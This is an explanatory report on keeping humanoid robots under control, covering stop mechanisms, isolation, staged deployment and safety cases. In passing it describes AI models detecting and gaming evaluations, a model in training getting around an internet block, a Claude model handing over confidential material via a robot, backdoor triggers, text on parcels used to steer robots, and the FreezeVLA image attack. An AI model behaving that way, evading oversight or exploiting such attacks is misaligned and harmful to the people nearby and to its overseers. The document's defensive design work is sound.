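Someone still has to notice that the robot needs stopping. An outward data diode lets a supervisor in another city watch live, but the supervisor has to phone the hospital to have the robot stopped. If the call takes a minute, a robot walking at one metre a second covers 60 metres. The person responsible for stopping it should therefore be in the building, with the transmitter in hand. The robot can help by showing its state with lights and sounds, as Vermeer and colleagues suggest for warehouses.

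#### A permission that runs out

The permission is a small signed file that lets the robot work for a fixed time, say 12 hours. Staff inspect the robot at the dock and renew the file. If they don't renew it, the safety computer makes the robot sit down when the time runs out and prevents it from moving again.

A robot that goes wrong at a random moment has an average of six hours left on its 12-hour permission, so the hospital still needs an emergency stop. Expiry is more useful for recalls. If the maker phones its customers about a dangerous fault, staff can stop renewing the permissions, and every robot they look after will be out of action within 12 hours without a technician having to travel. The permission file can also specify the oldest software version that may run, which stops a forgotten robot from working unpatched for months.

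An intruder in the main computer could set that computer's clock back, so the safety computer needs its own timer. The robot should return to the dock at least half an hour before its time runs out, so it doesn't have to sit down on a staircase. Renewal takes only a few hundred bytes, which can pass through a charging dock contact wired only to the safety computer, so the update dock can stay locked.

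This arrangement makes the dock a single point of failure. If it breaks, all the robots that depend on it stop within half a day, and an intruder who controls it can cause the same stoppage. A spare dock helps with breakdowns. The hospital could also give a manager a card that extends the permission by one shift, but it should count how often anyone uses the card, because if someone uses it every week, the expiry no longer restrains the robots.

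### The Asimov Box

A checker on the robot could reject a dangerous plan before anyone needs to press a stop button. Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) present such a device from Princeton University in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*. They borrowed its layout from nuclear inspections, in which the host country and the inspectors each supply part of the measuring equipment.

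The Asimov Box separates helping the user from enforcing the rules. A language model receives the user's request and writes a sequence of commands for the robot. These commands cross a one-way link to a checker, which does not receive the user's request. The checker can pass the commands to the motors, change them or drop them.

This should help against the film-script trick. A clever story may still mislead the language model, but the checker receives only the resulting plan. Because the link runs one way, the language model also can't query the checker to find out which plans would pass.

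Some plans are dangerous only in certain circumstances. In the presentation's example, a user asks the robot to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube may be aluminium or uranium. The checker handles the uncertainty in several steps:

1. It lists the possible interpretations, using a statistical method that makes the list long enough to include the right one in, for example, 90% of cases.
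2. If several remain, it uses a store of knowledge to discard the unreasonable ones.
3. If it is still unsure, it asks whether a physical test could change its decision, and runs the test only if the information is worth the cost.
4. It updates its picture of the scene and checks the plan again. It silently drops any plan that is unsafe or that it can't verify.

The robot could test the cube with a scale or a Geiger counter. The hospital's simple checking program misses swapped medicine labels, but a similar test might catch them if the checker had a scanner that could identify the medicine inside the box.

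Glaser and colleagues demonstrated the method on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. In their April 2026 presentation, they didn't report how many trials they ran, how many dangerous plans the checker caught or how many harmless ones it blocked. The prototype shows that the parts can work together, but a buyer can't yet estimate how much protection they provide.

A security designer shouldn't rely on the 90% figure either, because the statistical guarantee holds when new cases resemble the ones used to set up the method, and an attacker can choose an unusual case. The checker may also miss what the language model misses if both rely on similar AI models or the same camera.

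Speed also limits what the checker can do. It examines plans, while the movement network in Figure's humanoid sends out 200 sets of targets a second. Balance control has to stay outside the box, or a dropped plan could make a humanoid fall over. Silent rejection reveals little about the rules to an attacker, but it leaves a nurse unable to tell whether the robot has refused a job or broken down. A private log for the supervisor would solve this without explaining the decision to the person who made the request.

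### How long an offline robot waits for a patch

Suppose a maker announces a flaw and releases the fix on the same day. The hospital spends three days checking the fix, then waits for the robot's next visit to the update dock. If the checks finish at a random point between visits, the average wait is half the interval:

average exposure = checking time + half the docking interval

With daily docking, this gives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 days. With a visit every 30 days, it gives 3 + 15 = 18 days, and the longest wait is 33 days. If the maker fixes one flaw a month, the exposures add up to 42 days a year with daily docking and 216 with monthly visits. Releasing a patch gradually lengthens the wait for the last robots in a fleet.

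The risk during those days depends on who can reach the flaw. Anyone nearby could exploit it on a G1 with working Bluetooth for 18 days. If the hospital has removed the radios, only someone with a cable and a key to the storeroom may be able to. A site that keeps its radios therefore needs to dock its robots more often. For an urgent fix, any site can reduce the exposure to three days by bringing the robots in as soon as the checks finish, or it can leave them switched off until then.

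Fast updates have also caused serious harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Computers that were offline for the whole 78 minutes were unaffected. Many of the affected computers crashed at every restart before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

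There was no attacker, and a few hours of testing on an ordinary computer would have revealed the fault. If a similar file crashed the balance software on a fleet of humanoid robots, they could fall wherever they were. A network connection wouldn't necessarily help to repair them.

A faulty robot update can also be harder to notice. The Body Problem's *Designed In* describes a hypothetical case in which a logistics company accepts a routine update for its 300 robots. The updated robots grip objects 4% better in the maker's tests but move 12% more slowly in certain aisles, and the company has no way to detect the slowdown. This example is consistent with the limits of testing a model's weights.

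The hospital can use a rough calculation to decide how long to check a security fix before installing it. Suppose 1 fix in 100 has a serious fault, and three days of checks catch 80% of those faults. The checks would catch a serious fault in 0.8% of fixes. If a faulty fix and a successful attack through the known flaw would do equal harm, the delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of such an attack is below 0.8% over the three days, or about 1 in 375 a day. The chance is probably well below that for a robot without radios in a locked storeroom, but it may be above it for a robot with working Bluetooth in a public lobby once someone has published the attack.

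Separating security fixes from new abilities would improve both sides of this calculation. A small correction to the Bluetooth software may need only a day of checks, but if the maker puts it in the same file as new model weights, the correction has to wait weeks while the weights are checked.

### Where the law favours a connection

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, products should generally receive updates quickly. The Act covers products whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A robot that connects only to an update dock therefore seems to be covered. Under the requirements reproduced in Prighter's *Annex I*, security updates must, where applicable, install automatically by default, and users must be able to opt out of them or postpone them.

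That default favours a connection, but the Act leaves room for isolation. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs published on EUR-Lex, exempt products for which users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates, particularly in critical and industrial environments where an update could interfere with operations. This description fits a factory robot well and a household robot less well, although the household robot's owner can still opt out.

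Under the recitals, makers should tell users about flaws and supply fixes without delay, even when updates aren't automatic. They should also deliver security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible, which would help an isolated site more than a connected one. Support should last at least five years, or longer if the product is likely to be in use beyond that. A hospital that plans to keep its robot for ten years should get the support period in writing.

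The main duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* (2026) notes that the technical standards makers need for assessing their own products aren't available yet. An offline robot can't display its maker's warnings, so the hospital should register a phone number and an email address.

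The EU Machinery Regulation, which Agility Robotics expects to replace the older Machinery Directive in early 2027, is about physical safety. Its rules on protection against corruption require that connecting another device to a machine doesn't create a hazard. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III also requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. This favours having a link to the robot, which can stay within the building. A radio that only stops the robot would not be enough, because the supervisor also needs information from it. A buyer should ask the maker how its robot would comply without an outside connection.

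Industrial standards support isolation more strongly, though they don't require an air gap. IEC 62443, a series on industrial control system security, divides a site into zones and controls the connections between them. Underhill (2026), in *OT Security*, recommends treating humanoids as part of such a system, putting them on a separate network and keeping their control services off the public internet. Underhill also calls for signed updates, staged release and a way to return to the previous version.

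ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, is less help. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety, but the proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British standards body BSI, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. A designer could use it for a robot's arm but would need other guidance on the risks of walking.

US restrictions depend mainly on where a product comes from. The federal rule on connected vehicles targets Chinese and Russian connectivity components and software, and The Body Problem proposes the same approach for robots. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. In July 2026 it also banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids, as Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting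 China over national security* (2026) reports. These measures may keep out suppliers the government distrusts, but they don't require American makers to close their own remote access.

They also leave owners of older foreign robots needing patches, which China may now make harder to get. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that from 29 December 2026 Chinese exporters need licences for certain advanced robots and for software designed specifically for legged ones. It isn't clear whether a routine firmware fix counts as such software. If it did, and a licence took 45 days, the average exposure with monthly docking would rise from 18 days to 63. A hospital with a Chinese humanoid should ask the maker about this before it needs an urgent fix.

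## Widening physical ability and network access by stages

A hospital whose storeroom robot has behaved well will soon want it to do more. Nurses ask for deliveries to the wards, the supplier offers a faster arm, and a server in the building could plan the robot's work if somebody connected the two. Suppose the hospital makes all three changes in one week and the robot then knocks over a drip stand. The cause could be the crowded ward, the faster arm, a late command from the server, or any combination of them, which makes seven possible explanations. If the hospital had made only one change, there would be one new possible cause, and the hospital could undo that change while staff investigated.

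Staging means increasing a robot's physical capability, the openness of its setting and its connectivity separately. A stage is a permitted combination of the three, and a gate is the evidence required to enter the next stage.

The three still affect each other. If a network delays a stop command by half a second, a robot moving at 0.25 metres a second travels another 12.5 centimetres, and one moving at a metre a second travels another 50 centimetres. A network that passed its tests with a slow robot therefore needs new tests when the robot speeds up.

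### Published proposals

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the closest published scheme, with six levels from T0 to T5. A T0 robot may give impressive demonstrations, but nobody has backed up a claim that it is trustworthy. At T1, it performs a narrow routine under constant supervision, with independent limits on its speed, force and workspace. T2 covers selected skills, and T3 covers a complete task under validated conditions. A T4 robot performs several tasks and copes with foreseeable failures without immediate human help. At T5, the operator can keep the claim of trustworthiness valid while models, sites and equipment change.

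A level applies to one robot doing particular tasks in a particular setting, and it can't be higher than the weakest part of the safety evidence allows. A robot with a very general AI model may therefore stay at T1 because nobody monitors it properly, while a simple industrial machine reaches T4. A robot can lose its level if its configuration changes, the evidence expires, monitoring stops working or an incident remains unresolved.

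Yang and colleagues leave the numerical thresholds to each industry's standards. Their levels also don't grade connectivity. An air-gapped robot and an online one could both be rated T3, although a change of network or cloud service calls for a new assessment.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which draws examples from laboratory automation, sets out four steps that should come before an AI system works unattended for longer or on more devices. Developers first test the AI on recorded or simulated data. They then test it on real hardware with harmless materials and conservative limits. Next, experts supervise it on restricted procedures, with stop conditions fixed in advance. Finally, testers introduce faults, such as sensors that disagree.

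*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for rules on releasing, updating and withdrawing AI agents, based on the agents' autonomy, their capabilities and the sensitivity of their setting. Neither document sets separate stages for connectivity, and no published scheme for robots seems to do so.

### Precedents from laboratories, roads and warehouses

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND sort robots in a matrix of capability and context. They would allow a specialised vacuum cleaner in most homes and offices with few rules, require more rules near vulnerable people or on a military base, and ban it from the Oval Office. The matrix covers two of the three dimensions, but it doesn't specify what evidence would let a robot move from one cell to another.

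Microbiology laboratories use four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for the most dangerous, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply. Each level has a fixed list of equipment and practices, and a robot scheme could set out a similar list for each stage.

A good safety record might justify giving a robot's software more freedom, but it doesn't justify removing the force limits near people, because a robot strong enough to break someone's arm stays that strong however well it behaves. Similarly, a laboratory that has avoided accidents for ten years still isn't allowed to handle Ebola on an open bench, because the virus is as dangerous as ever.

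California's rules for driverless cars come closer to a ladder. Manufacturers test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to operate commercially. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the requirement for low-speed vehicles at only 10,000 miles. Until April 2026 the state excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

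California requires 50 times as many test miles for a heavy self-driving truck as for a slow self-driving vehicle. Robots that can do more harm should likewise need more safety evidence before they advance to the next stage. But 50,000 test miles is far too few to measure how often self-driving cars kill people, and California also requires a structured safety case.

The state has also returned a company to an earlier phase. In October 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, it suspended the company's driverless permits but left its permit to test with a safety driver. The new rules let local officials restrict driverless cars' access to certain areas during emergencies, according to *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026). The phases are little help with staging connectivity, because they concern the driver rather than the data link.

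Agility Robotics, a robot maker, has published plans for moving its robots into homes by stages. *The Realistic Pathway to Home* begins in fenced work cells, where a fall can't hurt anyone, and continues with a "cooperatively safe" robot that can leave the cell. *Humanoid Robots* starts in shop stockrooms, moves to the shop floor, at first only at night, and eventually reaches homes. Working at night is a good way to introduce a robot to a new place before it has to deal with crowds. This order also suits Agility's business, because warehouses already pay for simple work.

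Agility, however, doesn't leave network access until last. Its fleet software runs in Amazon's cloud, according to *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026), and the company's slides list over-the-air delivery of software and AI models. The robots are therefore online while still behind barriers.

### An illustrative ladder

The stages below are for a humanoid like the hospital's. They don't come from any standard, and the numbers in them are placeholders. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* notes that the ISO guidelines focus on robot arms, so a designer can't simply copy force limits from them.

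| Stage | Speed and arm force | Imports | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | No physical body | Anything that passes the checking station | Test results |
| 2. Fenced robot, no radio | Up to 1 metre a second and 100 newtons, with nobody inside the fence | By cable, between trials | Recordings, through a diode |
| 3. Mobile robot in a closed site, docked updates | 0.25 metres a second and 25 newtons at first, later 0.5 and 50 | Signed updates and maps, at the dock | Reports and short clips, through a diode at the dock |
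| 4. Site-only network | 0.5 metres a second and 50 newtons | Live plans from a server in the building. Software still at the dock | As in stage 3, plus live video to that server |
| 5. Filtered internet access | 0.5 metres a second and 50 newtons | Live plans from one approved outside server. Software still at the dock | As in stage 4, plus filtered images to the outside server |

Fifty newtons is about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. The robot may move faster and push harder inside the fence than outside it, because testers can safely see there what happens beyond the later limits. In stage 3, the robot moves to a more open setting at a lower speed, then the speed is raised in the same rooms. Only the network connection changes in stages 4 and 5.

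The speed limit does little to make falls less dangerous. A 68-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres a second has about 8.5 joules of kinetic energy, but a fall releases about 530 joules. Agility Robotics warns that a balancing robot can't simply limit its force, because it may need to push hard to stay upright. The limits in the table therefore apply to the arms, and staff still have to keep their distance.

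In stage 3, the robot's only radio is the receive-only one for stopping it. For stage 4, the hospital has to put back a Wi-Fi module, preferably one without Bluetooth, and add it to the channel inventory.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Events that force a step back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 varied tasks, including blocked paths and misleading signs, with every unsafe action explained and fixed | A failed security check sends the update back to the supplier |
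| 2 | 200 hours of work, a safe response to 100 deliberate faults, and no undeclared radio signals | An unexplained movement or a failed stop returns the robot to simulation |
| 3 | 2,000 hours, a successful stop in every drill, and one update installed and reversed | Contact with a person, a failed stop or an exit from the permitted area returns it to the fence |
| 4 | 2,000 hours, a failed takeover attempt by hired testers, and a full shift with the network unplugged | An unexplained command or an unlisted connection returns it to stage 3 |
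| 5 | No further stage. Staff repeat the stage 4 tests every three months | Contact with an unapproved address, or a breach at the supplier, returns it to stage 3 |

Ten robots working eight hours a day would complete the 4,200 hours in about 53 days. A fault that appears once in 10,000 hours would probably not appear in that time, so the safety case has to show which claims those hours of operation can support.

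In the last of these stages, the robot is connected to the network and works in a closed site. Ward deliveries would need further stages, perhaps beginning at night. The hospital could add those after stage 3 without connecting the robot.

### Making the step back work

If hired testers find a way into the network, the robot can return to stage 3 and keep working in the storeroom. If it hits someone, it goes back behind the fence. When nobody knows the cause of an incident, the hospital should reduce all three permissions until someone finds it.

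Unplugging a robot that has been online doesn't make it equivalent to one that has always been isolated, because an intruder may have left malicious code on it. Staff should reload its software from a clean copy before it re-enters stage 3. They also need proof that the robot can still work alone, since its onboard model may be badly out of date after a year of receiving plans from a server. To test this, the robot should work one shift a month with the network unplugged.

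Yang and colleagues list repeated replanning, longer task times and more frequent human intervention as signs that safety margins are shrinking, even when no single event counts as a failure. The hospital might require a review if interventions double within a month. It should write down these triggers before a stage begins, because after an incident, people who want to keep the robot running have a reason to dismiss the incident as a one-off.

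### Connect a weak body first, or perfect an offline one?

An owner following the ladder develops a physically capable robot offline and connects it to the network late. The owner could instead start by connecting a slow cart without arms, learn to secure the link, and add physical ability later.

| Threat | Weak robot online first | Capable robot offline first |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders hijack a fleet | Exposed at once, but each robot can do little | Mostly closed until connection, then serious |
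| A networked AI uses robots as tools | Exposed at once, with limited physical effect | Closed until connection, then serious |
| The robot's own AI reaches outside systems | Exposed at once. A weak body doesn't help | Closed until connection |
| A bad update changes every robot | Spreads fast, but the maker may be able to reverse it fast | Spreads slowly, and takes as long to reverse |
| Sensor data leaks | Exposed at once | Limited to what people carry out or a diode exports |
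| The robot injures someone nearby | Less likely to be serious | Exposed from the first day outside the fence |

Starting with the cart limits the harm from mistakes. If an intruder takes over 100 carts, the hospital has blocked corridors and a privacy breach, and it learns which of its defences failed. The danger is that the carts may not stay physically weak. Once they depend on their connection, someone will propose fitting them with arms, and few people will want to disconnect them to test the arms.

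Starting robots offline confines most failures to one room, but it postpones much of the danger until they are connected. If a maker perfects 1,000 humanoids offline and connects them all in one afternoon, it has a capable fleet online and no experience of defending one. Connecting ten, waiting a month and then connecting 100 would let the maker gain some of that experience while fewer robots are exposed.

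Starting offline seems better for a capable humanoid, because a stop button and a locked door help against one dangerous robot but do little against 1,000 at different sites. The hospital can still practise network security with online carts, as long as the carts share no accounts, servers or radio links with the humanoids.

Agility's order starts with a strong robot online behind a fence, which protects people during early network failures. But the connection is already open when the fence comes down, so a hijacking that would previously have damaged some boxes could then injure a worker. The robot should therefore also pass the network tests from stage 4 before the fence is removed.

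### When a clean record misleads

A robot tested inside a fence may have hurt nobody only because of the fence. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes how robot safety has widened from component failures to harmful contact with people, and then to unsafe decisions in unpredictable settings. Testing inside a fence is a good way to study components, but it shows much less about the decisions a robot will make around strangers.

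Barez goes further and argues that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine that works out its behaviour as it goes. This is too strong if taken literally, since a sturdy enough fence holds a robot whatever it does. His argument is more persuasive about letting the robot out, because a robot that behaves well in a cage may not do so in a room it has never seen.

The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a Claude model that refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text but, when steering a robot, was willing to photograph confidential material and hand it over. The institute worries more about robots that do well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm than about robots that obviously fail, because customers won't buy those.

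One remedy is to count broken safety rules as well as injuries. Yang and colleagues use the term "unsafe success" for a task that a robot completes by breaking a safety rule. Suppose a robot completes 970 of 1,000 deliveries but swings a box too close to someone's head in 12 of those 970. Its success rate is 97%, but only 95.8% of its deliveries are safe successes, and the 12 unsafe ones need investigating before the robot moves to the next stage.

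Testers can also simulate the next stage's conditions during the current one, for example by putting moving dummies inside the fence, or by adding artificial delays to the robot's commands before connecting it to a real network. These tests catch problems that testers anticipated but can miss others, so the first days of every new stage still need close supervision.

### Models that recognise a test

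Language models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. Alt and colleagues expect advanced robot models to do the same, especially in simulations that look artificial. If they are right, this would weaken stage 1, because a model that behaves well only in simulation could pass 10,000 tasks without showing how it behaves outside simulation. Realistic trials are expensive, and it would be unethical to recreate some dangerous situations with real people.

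The hospital can use simulation to reject bad models, and base later gates mainly on the robot's behavior during ordinary working shifts. Staff can leave an unexpected obstacle in the storeroom on a normal afternoon instead of announcing a test day.

An offline robot can detect that it has no network, which may also give it an obvious clue about its stage. Before stage 4, staff could connect it to a closed network with a few decoy servers and watch whether it contacts any that its job doesn't require. They shouldn't tell it anything false about the network. A model might recognise the decoys too, so the hardware limits on speed and force still matter.

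### Updates that add ability

A robot can gain abilities during a stage without any change to its body. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to Anthropic's robot dog by itself, but Opus 4.7 later operated the same kind of robot in minutes. Passing a gate with last year's model may therefore be weak evidence of what a robot can do with a newer one.

The hospital should base the physical limits on what the robot's body could do with the best available model controlling it, not with its current software. A clumsy humanoid that can lift 25 kilograms would then face the same limits as a skilful one of equal strength.

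New weights should also start at stage 1. If a site imports four updates a year and tests each for three weeks, first inside the fence and then on a few robots, some machines will be at a lower stage for 12 weeks of the year. The rest can keep working with the old version. Yang and colleagues would allow shorter, targeted tests after minor changes. That makes sense for a corrected map but is hard to justify for new weights.

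A maker might also use an update to quietly fix a fault that should have sent its robots back a stage. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) note in *Embodied AI* that Chinese officials announced rules for over-the-air updates to autonomous vehicles because an update could conceal a defect or contain bugs. The site should therefore ask for a list of the faults each update fixes and check it against its own incidents.

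### Robots that are already sold

Cruise owned its cars, so it could take them off the road and update their software. A maker that has sold 1,000 humanoids to separate owners may have no way to return them to an earlier stage, particularly if they are offline. If it asks the owners to unplug a network module and 90% comply, 100 robots remain connected.

The maker could sell the robot without its network module and supply the module only after the owner's site has passed the gate for stage 4. A robot that nobody had assessed would then stay offline by default. Expiring permissions can stop robots whose owners ignore a recall, and leasing gives the maker a legal right to collect them. These measures work best against neglect, because a determined owner could still buy a module elsewhere.

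### Competitors who skip stages

A company that spends a year on fenced trials may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that at least two companies have promised to ship humanoids to homes in 2026, while Agility argues that homes should come last. Perlo and colleagues expect financial incentives to lead companies to put speed ahead of safety, although they acknowledge that a good safety record could become a selling point.

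A permit system like California's is the most direct answer because it applies to every company that wants to operate in the state. Perlo and colleagues propose mandatory certification for robots, with stricter requirements for more capable machines and more sensitive settings. Such certification would be hard to set up now, since *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) finds few comprehensive frameworks for humanoids and little agreement on how much risk is acceptable in homes and public places.

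Until such rules exist, large buyers can require some of the stages. A hospital could refuse to buy any humanoid that won't start without an internet connection, and withhold the final payment until the robot passes the gate for stage 3. This would give suppliers a reason to build robots that work offline, but a household buying one robot has much less bargaining power.

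## Writing and judging the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A buyer who withholds payment until a robot passes a gate needs this argument as well as the photographs, test logs and certificates, to see how each item bears on the danger and decide whether the evidence is good enough.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

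### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "no robot in this building has a working Wi-Fi radio". Evidence is a record, such as photographs of empty sockets. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it has to establish that the Wi-Fi chip sat only in that socket, that the photographs show these particular robots, and that nobody has opened one since. A defeater is something that would make one of those steps fail if it were true, such as a technician having fitted a new main board last week.

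Writers often skip the argument linking the evidence to the claim because the link looks obvious to them. Feakins and colleagues found an example in a template for frontier AI (the most capable general models). It put evidence directly under a claim that the system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no explanation of why the evidence was sufficient.

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how a goal divides into smaller ones. A circle holds evidence, and a small diamond marks a goal that still has no support. Other shapes record the setting and the assumptions. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

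A circle in the diagram has to refer to data or a test result. A supplier's written assurance that its robot is secure can't go in one, because it is another claim that needs its own evidence. The diagram makes it easy to spot a claim with nothing under it, but the tests it cites can still be poor.

Defeaters belong in a list kept with the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a list for an example company called RobotCorp, and some entries remain open. One is that working with AI agents for a long time may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. According to the entry, neither more evidence nor better arguments can resolve this. A case can still hold with open defeaters, and its owner can use them to decide where to do more work or which risks to accept.

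Some risk always remains. British practice requires the owner to reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A named person then accepts the remaining risk.

### Borrowing from driverless vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is probably the most detailed model for a mobile robot's safety case. It lists the topics the case must cover, but the manufacturer chooses how to make its vehicle safe. The standard contains no crash test or pass mark. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes the first edition, from April 2020, as 281 pages about the quality of the safety argument.

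A humanoid's maker can reuse UL 4600's layout but only some of its content. UL wrote the 2020 edition's lists of prompts for light road vehicles and made no specific attempt to cover other machines. UL's *Intent and key principles* anticipates later standards that adapt UL 4600 to other products. Until one exists for humanoids, the maker has to write its own prompts for things cars don't do, such as falling over, opening doors and picking up knives.

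Road vehicles also have a baseline for comparison. A bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of driverless trucks to establish a safety case, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes UL 4600. The case would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one without the automated system. Decades of crash records make that comparison possible. No similar records exist of how safely people do a robot's tasks, such as unpacking boxes, while someone tries to take control of them.

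### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers could use safety cases to explain why a model is safe to develop or release. OpenAI adopted a version of this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models in training got around an internet block. OpenAI now thinks a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

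A robot owner can learn most from OpenAI's review procedure. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for flaws in the finished case and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the contents of the case. If anyone finds a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately activates its plan for pausing all affected runs.

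A warehouse has no chief scientist, but it could give vetoes to its operations manager, its safety officer and a representative of the staff who work near the robots.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now combines several layers of protection and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A safety case for isolated robots should likewise include a safeguard that still works if the isolation fails.

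### A case for 50 humanoids in a closed warehouse

Suppose a company runs 50 humanoid robots in a warehouse closed to the public. Each robot's only radio is a receiver for the "continue" signal, and the robot sits down if it loses that signal. Updates come in by cable at a locked dock, and logs go out through a data diode. Nobody seems to have published a safety case for a site like this, so the one below is a worked example.

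The top claim is that no outside party or system can direct the robots to cause serious harm. Each term needs a definition. "Serious harm" could mean any injury that needs hospital treatment. "Outside party" should include the robots' maker, because the update dock is the widest remaining route to the robots, and exempting the maker would leave the dock out of the case.

"No outside party can" is also too absolute, since no evidence could prove it for an attacker with unlimited time, so the company should describe the attacker it has in mind. In this example, the attacker has a robot of the same model, a copy of its software, six months to prepare and one stolen key, but no willing accomplice on the staff.

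The claim doesn't cover a malicious employee, a robot that accidentally falls on someone or a leak of camera footage. Those risks need separate safety cases, and a manager told only that "the safety case passed" may not realise this.

The argument divides the top claim by route. An outsider's orders could reach the robots directly as data, inside an approved update, through their cameras and microphones, or through a member of staff. The argument also includes a claim about exports, because data that leaves can help an attacker prepare, and a claim about stopping the robots, which limits the harm if another claim is false.

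| Claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels: no device outside the building can send data to a robot | Channel inventory, photographs of all 50 robots, radio measurements | A repair added a radio that nobody listed | A radio laboratory that the maker doesn't pay |
| Imports: no update lets an outsider direct a robot to cause serious harm | Signature records, results from simulation and the cage, a trial on five robots | A backdoor has a trigger that no tester showed to the robot | Security testers who work for the warehouse and have the model's weights |
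| Exports: the log link carries nothing inward, and the logs don't help anyone prepare an attack | Photograph of the diode's inside unit, failed attempts to send data back, samples of exported logs | Someone doctors the recordings, which then train the next model | A network engineer for the link, and an outside auditor for the maker's training records |
| Surroundings: nothing an outsider places near a robot makes it cause serious harm | Trials with misleading signs, records of actions that a separate program blocked | Goods with text on them arrive from outside every day | Testers who choose their own signs |
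| People: no outsider can direct the robots through staff or contractors | Dock records with two signatures, test phone calls, unannounced visits at night | Staff no longer follow the procedure in the records | Someone who doesn't report to the warehouse manager |
| Stopping: staff can stop all 50 robots before anyone suffers serious harm | Timed drills, some with the main computer switched off | The robot is already within reach of a person | A machinery safety assessor |

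Strangers can't enter the warehouse, but anyone who can pay for delivery can send in a parcel with text printed on it, which puts that text close to a robot's cameras while the robot holds the box. Relabelling goods on arrival would help, but the robot may still see the original printing. The company should therefore base this claim mainly on the separate program, which could block any arm movement near a person regardless of what the AI model has read. The testers would then try to get past that program, which is much simpler than the model and easier to check.

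Exported logs make parcels more dangerous because someone who can read the logs at the maker's end can find out whether a particular parcel changed a robot's behaviour, and then send a more effective one. Removing images and parcel numbers from the logs takes away most of that feedback.

The claim about people is the hardest to support because those same people write the records. A hired tester can phone the night shift, pretend to work for the robot's maker and ask someone to type a command. If 2 calls out of 20 succeed, the claim is false as written. The company could then require a second person to approve every command at the dock and repeat the calls a few months later.

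IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each job to shut itself down. The warehouse should separate its stop control in the same way, but a 35-second delay would be too long because a humanoid walking at half a metre a second would cover 17.5 metres in that time.

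The stop shouldn't pass through the robot's AI model either. The Robot Report describes FreezeVLA, an attack in which a single image made a model unresponsive to later instructions. Even a hundred drills in which the robot stops when told to would be no evidence that it would stop in that condition, so some drills need the main computer switched off.

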